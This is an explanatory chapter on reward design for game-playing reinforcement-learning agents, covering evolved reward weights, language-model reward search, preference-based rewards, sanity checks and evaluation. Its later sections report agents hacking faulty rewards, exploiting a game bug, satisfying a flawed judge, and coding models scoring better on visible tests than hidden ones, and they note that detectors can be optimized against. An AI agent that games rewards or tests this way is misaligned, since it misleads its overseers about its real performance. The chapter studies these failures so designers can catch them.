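### Evolving the weights in Quake III

The designers of the Rocket League and Dota 2 agents decided when to change the reward. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), a population of agents evolved its own reward weights instead. The agents played Capture the Flag in teams of two in the shooting game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, and can send opponents back to their base by tagging them with a shot. As in Rocket League, a match lasts five minutes and each agent makes 4,500 decisions.

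Each agent had its own weights for 13 events, such as capturing a flag, tagging an opponent or being tagged. The standard Quake scoring gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries a flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. The other seven events earn nothing. The researchers instead started each agent with random weights between 0.1 and 10 in size, positive for events that help its team and negative for those that hurt it.

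Training then worked at two levels:

- Each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of its own weighted rewards.
- The researchers estimated from match results how likely each agent was to beat another one. If an agent was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger agent's policy, weights and training settings, and each copied value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

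After each such change, an agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. With 13 weights, about half the copies changed at least one, and doubling a weight took four increases of 20%.

This process discourages farming. An agent with a high weight for picking up flags might learn to collect them without carrying them home. It would earn plenty of its own reward but lose matches, so it would eventually copy a better agent's weights. The weights can also change as the population improves, so the agents get a training schedule without anyone having to write one.

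The method still depends on human judgement. DeepMind describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won, but its researchers also chose the 13 events and decided which were good or bad. Because changes of 20% can never turn a positive weight negative, evolution could not have found a correction like OpenAI's negative weight for kills in Dota 2, which offset reward the agent received elsewhere.

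Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents in parallel, each for about 450,000 games, and compared them with simpler versions.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-play, rewarded only for winning, drawing or losing | Learned nothing |
| Self-play with the standard Quake points | Improved, but levelled off below strong human players |
| Full method, with evolved weights | Became considerably better than strong human players |

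The full method also included a population of varied opponents and a network that worked on two timescales, so the evolved weights don't account for the whole difference between the last two rows. The result in the first row may be due as much to discounting as to rewards. If the win-only agent used the paper's discount factor of 0.99, then at the start of a match the final outcome counted for about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value, and 30 seconds before the end it still counted for only 1%. OpenAI's win-only agent had a much higher discount factor and did learn.

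### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model may need less shaping early on, because the model's earlier training text often includes the rules of the game and advice on how to play it. It may therefore win occasionally from the start of reward training, while an agent learning car football from scratch must first learn to find the ball.

Developers often train such agents by having them attempt the same task several times and favouring the attempts that score above the group's average. With a result-only reward, the agent learns nothing from a group if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The table shows how often this happens with eight independent attempts.

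| Chance of winning each attempt | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

The agent learns most when it wins about half the time, as in AlphaZero's self-play, so a designer can choose opponents or tasks of suitable difficulty before adding any reward terms. But even when a group of attempts includes both wins and losses, the results don't show which steps helped. PGPO's potentials, estimated from groups of attempts, are one way to assign credit to individual steps.

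## Searching for a reward function by hand and by language model

Designers rarely know in advance which reward terms and weights will work, so they usually write some terms, train an agent, watch it play, adjust the terms and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. A designer who stops as soon as the agent plays well can't tell whether the reward function is good in general or only suits that agent's training settings.

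### Rewards that fit one training setup

Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers. The table shows the true score and a reward function that one expert wrote.

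| State | True score | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The researchers trained agents by Q-learning on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents collected during training. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so two reward functions kept the same order only about 54% of the time. One reward function gave −1 in every state except "neither", where it gave 0.1. Agents trained on it were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

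Some of this reshuffling is unsurprising because the discount factor is part of what the agent maximises, so a reward function can describe the task correctly at one value and wrongly at another. The researchers had also removed only the most obviously wrong reward functions. A stronger test used 107 expert-written reward functions that rewarded the right behavior in at least the easy layouts. Across four learning algorithms, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

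Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Weights copied from another project, such as Zealan's for Rocket League, may therefore not suit an agent with a different algorithm or discount factor. Overfitting also makes ablations harder to interpret. If a designer tuned the reward with a component in place, removing that component may hurt the agent only because the remaining terms are no longer well tuned.

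### Experts who rate one move at a time

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could for the same game. The participants chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward function, and tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. All but one participant added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

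The correct policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted reward functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The most common cause of errors was that participants rated how good each state was on its own, which 83% of them did at some point. The expert whose reward appears in the table reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst was better than eating.

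The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so this ranking can fail even though it sounds sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a successful trip, the agent earns 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of nine thirsty steps back, for a total of 3.7 points in 28 steps. It can earn up to 8.4 points in the same time by staying at the water and drinking, so the best policy is never to eat. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

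Overfitting appeared here too. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. However, "clearly better" meant only four more fed steps per 200-step episode, and the test did not account for which algorithm each participant had chosen. The result therefore shows that these rewards transfer poorly between algorithms, but it does not show that participants chose badly for their own agents.

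Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, a fixed one that represents the true goal and one for training that the designer can adjust. The Quake III agents had this separation, since match results determined which evolved weights survived.

### Automating the loop

Once the true goal has its own measure, a program can do the searching. It looks for the reward function R that maximises

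F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that training produces with R, and F measures how good that policy is. Each value of F requires a full training run, so a program that guesses blindly soon becomes too expensive. A language model can make better guesses because it can read a description of the task and write the reward as code.

Eureka, published in 2023, made this approach well known. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, Eureka's language model reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. It then shows the language model how each reward term changed during training and asks for an improved version. In one round on a button-pressing robot task, the best of eight reward functions led to 89%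 success and the worst led to 0%.

The comparison covered six published methods on 21 robot-control tasks, and most of the methods performed about equally well. The researchers tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought less improvement, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

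Results from small grid games are similarly mixed. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model either wrote a reward function once or revised it up to three times after short test runs. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

| Game | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach the exit | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
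| Find a key and search a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Cross a gap in a strip of lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |

One failed reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the key-and-door game only about 5% of the time. A simple check for high reward with low success can catch this, but it also raised false alarms that led the language model to change rewards that were working.

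Much of the improvement came from giving the language model a list of common mistakes. With only the success rate and average reward as feedback, its revisions reached 69% in the key-and-door game and 12% in the corridor game. With the list added, they reached 88% and 71%. In a fairer comparison, the single attempt also received the list, and revision then had no statistically clear advantage over it in either game with any of three language models.

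### From a sentence to a racing agent

Eureka needs a task score, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that people still have to design such scores. In Gran Turismo, designing a score for sportsmanship is about as hard as designing a reward for it. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Their whole instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

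Each round of their search had four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o described possible reward terms in English, then wrote the code and chose the weights. It saw the names and descriptions of the game's variables but not the simulator's code. If the reward code crashed on random inputs, the system sent the error back for correction.
2. The system collected ten reward functions in this way and trained agents on five of them.
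3. GPT-4.1 compared the five agents in all ten possible pairs, and the system ranked them by the results.
4. One of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote comments. GPT-4o received these comments with the agent's reward code and a record of what each term had paid during training.

For each comparison, GPT-4.1 received video and game data from the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter. It described the two agents' driving in 15-second clips, and a language model then chose a winner based on the descriptions.

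To choose five reward functions from ten, the system checked how well each one agreed with the judge's earlier choices:

alignment = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

A reward function that agrees with 24 of 30 earlier choices scores 0.6. Ma and colleagues later found that this filter needs about 100 comparisons to predict reliably which agents the judge will prefer. Each of the four rounds added only ten, so the filter had at most 30 comparisons in the last round and probably didn't help much.

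The researchers ran the whole search ten times. They also tested a version that wrote and trained only one reward function per round, and another in which a language model, rather than a person, wrote the comments. For evaluation, each final agent raced against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting in last place. "Within limits" means the agent met the GT Sophy-based thresholds for contact and time off course.

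| Method | Searches within limits | Searches that beat GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy, with its hand-made reward | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

A single sentence and a few written comments therefore produced a reward function that could compete with one that experts had refined over years. But seven of the ten full searches did not beat GT Sophy, and the 243-metre result came from the best of the ten, so a designer who runs only one search should expect a worse result.

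People also contributed more than the sentence and the comments. The researchers carefully named and described the game's variables, and GPT-4o may have read the 2022 paper on GT Sophy's reward. All 200 reward functions from the full searches included terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and 91% included one for smooth driving. GT Sophy's reward has mostly the same terms. However, the generated rewards most similar to GT Sophy's did not lead to noticeably better results.

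The search needed a lot of computing. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues trained each agent in the search for a fifth of that time, or about two days, so four rounds of five agents would take about 40 days on the same equipment. Training the final agent would take another ten. The version with one reward function per round used a fifth as much training during the search, so extra computing partly explains the full search's better results. Repeated training is also still the main limitation of later methods such as *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the attempts as a search tree.

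The method was most convenient for behavior that nobody had written a reward for. Ma and colleagues asked for an agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible. They needed only one search for each, although they judged the results by eye and can't say how close to optimal the driving was.

### Does the judge become the new target?

A search that keeps whatever the judge prefers may find agents that satisfy the judge without playing well. Consistent mistakes by the judge are more dangerous than random ones, which waste some training runs but don't favor any particular fault. If the judge consistently overlooks light contact between cars, for example, every round will favor agents that push other cars.

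Ma and colleagues compared their judge with ten people who knew the game. Two people agreed on which agent was better 79% of the time, and the judge's choice matched a person's 74% of the time. When the judge had only video, this fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on the game data. These figures suggest that the judge is reliable for typical pairs of agents, but they are averages and could hide a mistake it makes consistently.

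Such a mistake occurs in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations over many turns. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two positions would lead to a higher final score. In about a quarter of the pairs, the position with the higher current score finished with the lower one, for example because the other player had made investments that hadn't yet raised their score. On these pairs, five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, were right only 26–34% of the time, worse than guessing. On the other pairs, they were right about 80% of the time. A judge with 30% accuracy on a quarter of the pairs and 80% on the rest is right about 68% of the time, so overall accuracy can hide the mistake. Warning the models that the score could mislead them barely helped.

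The Gran Turismo searches give weaker evidence of exploitation. Without human comments, the agents' results diverged from round to round, and seven of the ten final agents exceeded the limits on contact or time off course. But the full search used the same judge to choose the top agent, and all ten agents stayed within the limits. The person's comments evidently corrected faults that the models missed or handled badly. The search also optimized only weakly for the judge's opinion, since the judge picked one agent out of five only four times. An agent trained with that opinion as its reward would have millions of steps in which to find a weakness.

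A task score can also be a poor target. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for simulated humanoids earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

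A judge given only video can't measure that force. The researchers also found that their vision-language judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the result. But the search methods that never used the benchmark's score didn't reliably produce natural movement either, so selecting for the score can't be the only cause of unnatural movement.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

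A designer can also skip the code and train a neural network to predict which of two recorded clips a person will prefer. The network gives each moment of play a reward. If the rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

A difference of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made, and the agent then learns from the network's rewards. Muslimani and colleagues trained their reward model for Gran Turismo 7 on comparisons of this kind.

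This suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a driving style. But the designer can't read the result as a list of terms and weights, so a loophole is harder to spot. REvolve, a method for tasks such as driving, combines the two approaches. A language model writes the reward code, and people compare videos to choose which versions to keep.

Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. If both clips last four seconds, adding 0.01 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so people's choices can't be used to tell whether the reward should include it. Over a five-minute Rocket League match, it adds 45 to the total reward, which may lead the agent to avoid scoring if a goal ends the episode. The designer has to settle this separately, for example by comparing whole matches of different lengths.

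A short clip may also end before the benefits of a good decision appear. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts giving an agent feedback judged its immediate behavior, much as the experts in Hungry Thirsty did. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn the same bias.

Liu and colleagues measured this using a language model's judgements instead of people's. They trained two small models on the same pairs of Freeciv positions. One learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences, much like the NetHack reward model that Dharna and colleagues describe. The other learned from the results of playing each position to the end many times. On pairs where the current score is misleading, the model trained on preferences was right 39% of the time and the model trained on results 61%. A fuller version of the model trained on results reached 78%.

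They then used this judge to reward an agent for changes in a position's potential, which came from the judge's comparisons of the position with reference positions whose final scores were known. In training that started with 80 turns left, the agent's final score rose by 8.9 points with this reward. It rose by 5.0 points when the agent was rewarded only for its final score, and by 0.8 when it was rewarded for changes in its current score.

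In the first 30 turns of a full game, however, the judge's ratings hardly distinguished good positions from bad ones. The researchers therefore used the current or final score as the reward early in each game and phased in the judge around turn 35. After the last stage of training, the better of these two mixtures averaged 23.4 points in full 120-turn games. Agents that had never used the judge averaged 23.3 with the current score as their reward and 23.2 with the final score, and agents rewarded by the judge alone averaged 21.3.

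## Testing whether the reward measures good play

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training an agent by writing down a few imagined matches, ranking them by how well the agent played, and computing the return for each. If a worse match has a higher return than a better one, the reward function has a fault. Because this check involves no training, its result doesn't depend on the choice of learning algorithm, whereas the rankings of rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiments did.

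### A match of soft touches

Suppose a car-football agent earns 10 for a goal, loses 10 for conceding one, and earns 0.1 for each touch. The table lists five imagined matches from best to worst, though the last two are about equally bad. The returns are undiscounted sums over each match.

| Match | Touches | Average change in ball speed | 0.1 per touch | 0.03 per touch | Graded touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
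| 2–0 win | 40 | 30% | 24 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 1–0 win | 60 | 20% | 16 | 11.8 | 13 |
| 0–0 draw | 50 | 20% | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0–1 loss, pushing the ball softly | 300 | 1% | 20 | −1 | −9.25 |
| 0–1 loss, touching the ball at every step | 4,500 | 1% | 440 | 125 | 1.25 |

At 0.1 per touch, the loss with 300 soft touches earns more than the 1–0 win. The loss earns less than the draw only if the touch weight w is below 0.04, because −10 + 300w must be less than 50w. At 0.03, the first four matches are in the right order.

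The designer adds the fifth match as an extreme case to find the most that touching the ball can earn. With a touch weight of 0.03, it still earns more than every other match. Lowering the weight below about 0.002 would fix this, but a beginner's first 40 touches would then earn less than 0.1 points in total, too little to guide it much. Grading each touch by the change in the ball's speed works better. With a weight of 0.25 for a change equal to the ball's top speed, all three better matches earn more than both losses.

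A designer can test discounting better by comparing short situations than whole matches, because a goal late in a match counts for almost nothing at kick-off. With a reward of 0.03 per touch and a discount half-life of ten seconds, pushing the ball forever is worth 6.5 points, more than the 5 points for a goal ten seconds away. With graded touches, the same pushing is worth about 0.5 points.

### Eight sanity checks

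*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for reward functions, including the ranking test. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning. The table adapts all eight checks to car football.

| Check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of playing instead of a result? | Speed towards the ball |
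| Preference order | Can a worse match earn more? | The match of soft touches |
| Risk | Which gambles would increase the expected return? | Leaving the goal open to attack |
| Loopholes | Does a trained agent repeat a bad habit that earns reward? | Pushing the ball along a wall |
| Missing results | Does the reward ignore something the designer cares about? | Ramming opponents |
| Redundancy | Do several terms measure the same result? | A shot and the goal it produces |
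| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until one agent played well? | Weights from a single successful run |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the discount factor, the step length and what ends an episode? | Four ticks per action or eight |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. For the ranking check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate the returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping terms. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

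The risk check uses three outcomes: a bad one A, a safe one B and a good one C. The designer finds the probability p of the good outcome at which gambling is worth exactly as much as playing safe:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Moschopoulos and colleagues use weights of 10 for a goal and −3 for conceding. If playing safe earns 0, the break-even scoring probability p is 3/13, or about 23%. If the other terms cancel out, the agent gains from any gamble that scores more often than that, even if it concedes the rest of the time. Weights of equal size raise the threshold to 50%.

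Even a 50% threshold can be too low if the designer cares only about winning. Suppose the agent leads by one goal with 20 seconds left and wins 95% of the time if it sits back. Another goal makes the win certain, and conceding reduces the chance of winning to 50%. The gamble is worth taking only if p exceeds 90%. No fixed pair of goal weights can give both thresholds, so the designer would have to make the reward depend on the score and the time left, or rely more on the result.

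Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that none of the nine reward functions in the driving study required a car to crash less often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A possible defense of such mild penalties is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an untrained agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

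*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that people can't do some of these checks by hand in a complex task, especially the search for unintended incentives. This is a fair criticism if the checks are meant to prove that a reward is safe. They can still find faults, because one pair of matches that the reward ranks in the wrong order is enough to reveal a fault.

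### Scoring the ranking

With more than a few matches, a designer needs a measure of how well two rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which resembles Ma and colleagues' alignment score but also allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person's judgement and the return rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only in return, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. The first four matches above form six pairs. With a reward of 0.1 per touch, the return ranks four pairs in the same order as the person and two in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. With 0.03 per touch, all six pairs are in the same order, so the coefficient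 is 1.

Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in an endless game if all the compared behaviors start from the same distribution of states. This is useful because such shaping doesn't change which policy is best either.

In a later experiment, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The groups were tiny and results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Tuning was still slow even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 changes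 to the weights.

A perfect coefficient shows agreement only on the behavior in the list. In Gran Turismo, rewards that agreed almost perfectly on recorded driving still produced agents with different collision rates. Designers therefore need to add new kinds of play to the list as they appear in training.

### Separate records for each term

During training, the total reward can hide a change in where the reward comes from. Suppose an agent earns 6 points a minute from touches, 12 from the ball's speed towards the goal and 8 from goals. Later it earns 19, 12 and 5. The total has risen from 26 to 36, but the agent scores less often. Recording each term separately makes this change visible. It also helps to record the raw counts of touches and goals, because these remain comparable when the weights change.

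Knox and colleagues similarly recommend separating the true reward's return from the return with shaping. If only the return with shaping rises, the agent has learned to satisfy the shaping terms.

When a goal ends the episode, reward per minute is a safer way to compare agents than total reward per episode. A beginner that collects 0.2 points a second for two minutes gets 24 points. A better agent that collects 0.3 points a second and scores a 10-point goal after 30 seconds gets 19 points. The better agent's total is lower, but it gets 38 points per minute compared with the beginner's 12.

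The designer still has to watch the play, using the records to choose which matches to view. Those with a high return and a bad result are a good place to start. To test a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of the recorded play with that of the same play with the bad behavior edited out. Suppose an agent with an open goal pushes the ball against a wall for 20 seconds before it scores. At 0.1 per touch and a discount half-life of ten seconds, the pushing earns about 16.3 points and the delayed goal 2.5. The total of about 18.8 is more than the 10 points the agent would have earned by scoring immediately, so it has found a loophole.

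### Ratings against older versions

In self-play, rising reward doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is getting better at winning. If both players learn to touch the ball twice as often, both earn twice as much reward from touches, even if neither has become harder to beat. With a fully zero-sum reward, the average over both players is always zero, so it doesn't measure improvement. The win rate doesn't either, because an agent wins on average half its decisive games against an exact copy of itself.

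Matches against saved versions give the designer a fixed comparison. The Elo system, which chess federations use, turns the results into ratings. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, player A's expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each game, an agent's Elo rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the change. A new version that scores 64% against an old one is about 100 points stronger.

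A few games are seldom enough to measure the difference in strength between two agents. If one agent wins 64 of 100 decisive games, its true advantage is plausibly anywhere from about 30 to 180 Elo points. Telling a 52% win rate from an even match takes about 2,500 games, or 208 hours at five minutes per game, so designers run these matches in a simulator faster than real time.

The choice of old opponents matters too. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 in 70% of games, and version 3 beats version 2 in 70%. Elo predicts that version 3 will beat version 1 in about 84%. But version 3 may have learned a trick that works only against version 2, and lose to version 1. A designer who tests each version only against the one before it would see steady progress, while testing against a range of saved versions can reveal losses to older ones.

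But all those versions come from the same training run, so they may share a weakness that none of them exploits. Nexto's habit of waiting in goal succeeded against copies of itself, and only opponents with a different style could show its drawbacks. Gran Turismo's stewards and test drivers judged the agent from outside its training run.

### How faulty rewards behave as agents improve

A reward function that passes these tests with a weak agent may still fail with a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments. They trained each agent on a faulty reward and measured its play with a separate true reward. They then enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

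| Environment | What the agent controls | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Some of the cars on a highway | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | Social-distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | A patient's insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane flying over a river | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the faulty rewards had the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the environment.

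In one traffic task, the true reward favored short commutes, but the agents earned reward for high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with networks above a certain size learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway went faster, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change in behavior a phase transition. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning of this failure.

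The Riverraid results were more encouraging. One faulty reward favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which gave them a lot of the faulty reward.

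In the other Riverraid task, the reward penalized jerky movement too lightly. A larger network did no harm, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Designers can easily miss the fall because, as Knox and colleagues suspect, they tend to train the final agent for longer than the trial agents they used to choose the reward.

For most of the faulty rewards, including several that agents hacked, matches with a higher faulty reward also tended to have a higher true reward. A positive correlation in recorded play is therefore weak evidence that a reward will stay reliable under further training.

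### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If the true reward is hard to measure, a designer might look for policies that behave unusually. Pan and colleagues tested this with 74 traffic and epidemic policies, 38 of which had been labelled problematic by one of the researchers. Each detector compared a policy with a trusted one that had acceptable results, measuring how much their action probabilities differed in the same situations.

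The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one; random guessing would score 50%. The first two detectors each average a different measure of distance over time. The third uses the range of the second detector's measure.

| Task and fault | Jensen–Shannon, average | Hellinger, average | Hellinger, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
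| Highway merge, only part of the road counted | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45% | 60% | 88% |

No detector worked well on every task. A policy's distance from the trusted one doesn't by itself show whether the change is harmful, because a policy that plays much better also acts differently. Pan and colleagues add that using a detector during training would optimize the agent against it, so the detector would have to be hard to fool.

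*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into text-based games, so a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. A car-football designer could similarly add a harmless spot in the arena where touches count double. This would show whether an agent looks for such exploits, but not whether the reward contains others the designer doesn't know about.

### Later evidence on stronger agents

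Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in true reward in many small artificial environments. They mixed a true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions and optimized the mixture more and more strongly. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments, an effect they call common but not universal. Their rewards were random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a designer's reward will fail in a real game.

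They also explain why behavior can change suddenly. Like Skalse and colleagues, they describe a policy by its visit counts. The possible combinations of these counts form a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner is a policy without random choices. Optimizing a reward means moving across this shape in the direction the reward favors. If the faulty reward points in a slightly wrong direction, the agent may still end at a good corner. Beyond a certain angle, a different corner scores highest under the faulty reward, and the agent's final policy switches to it. The racing team that switched from aggressive to timid driving near λ = 1.5 is a simple example.

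*Correlated Proxies* reused the traffic, epidemic and glucose environments and again found that optimizing the faulty rewards led to worse results than an ordinary starting policy. Penalizing the agent for moving too far from that starting policy reduced the damage. The penalty worked better when it compared the situations the policies reached rather than the actions they chose, perhaps because a few unusual actions can lead to very different situations. Comparing situations might also improve the detectors, which compared only actions.

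Results from coding agents complicate the claim that more capable agents exploit rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared language models' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, though none eliminated it. These models also had a written description of what the software should do, whereas the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments had only the reward to learn from. Greater ability may therefore help an agent work out what the designer wants if it has information beyond the reward.

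### When the agent learns the wrong aim

An agent can also fail when the reward is correct. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the right end. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or runs out of time, and the coin gives the only reward, so the agent has no shaping terms to exploit.

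In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so training didn't favour one goal over the other.

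This differs from reward hacking because the agent earns little reward in the changed levels. The reward records from training would have looked perfect.

Even the success rate in the changed levels can mislead unless it is compared with a simple baseline. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a program that just cycled through moves to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters.

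Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value function gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases, whereas an agent seeking the wall would have stopped there. The policy had apparently learned to go right instead of toward the coin, while the value function had learned to expect reward at the wall.

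Agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to reach cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. A designer can't assume that a little variety will be enough in every game.

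In a different maze, where agents couldn't rely on a fixed location, they learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward doesn't distinguish whether color or shape is the intended goal, so the designer has to include levels in which only one of them earns the reward.

In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. A car-football agent that trains with scarce boost might keep collecting it even when its tank is nearly full.

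For car football, useful changes include swapping the ends, starting the ball and cars in unusual positions, and varying the amount of boost. If an agent has always attacked the same end, it may have learned to push the ball in one direction instead of towards the opponents' goal. The opponents should also vary in how early they challenge, how often they pass and how quickly they react. Some should never appear in training, because an agent that practises against a test opponent can learn that opponent's habits instead of learning to defend.
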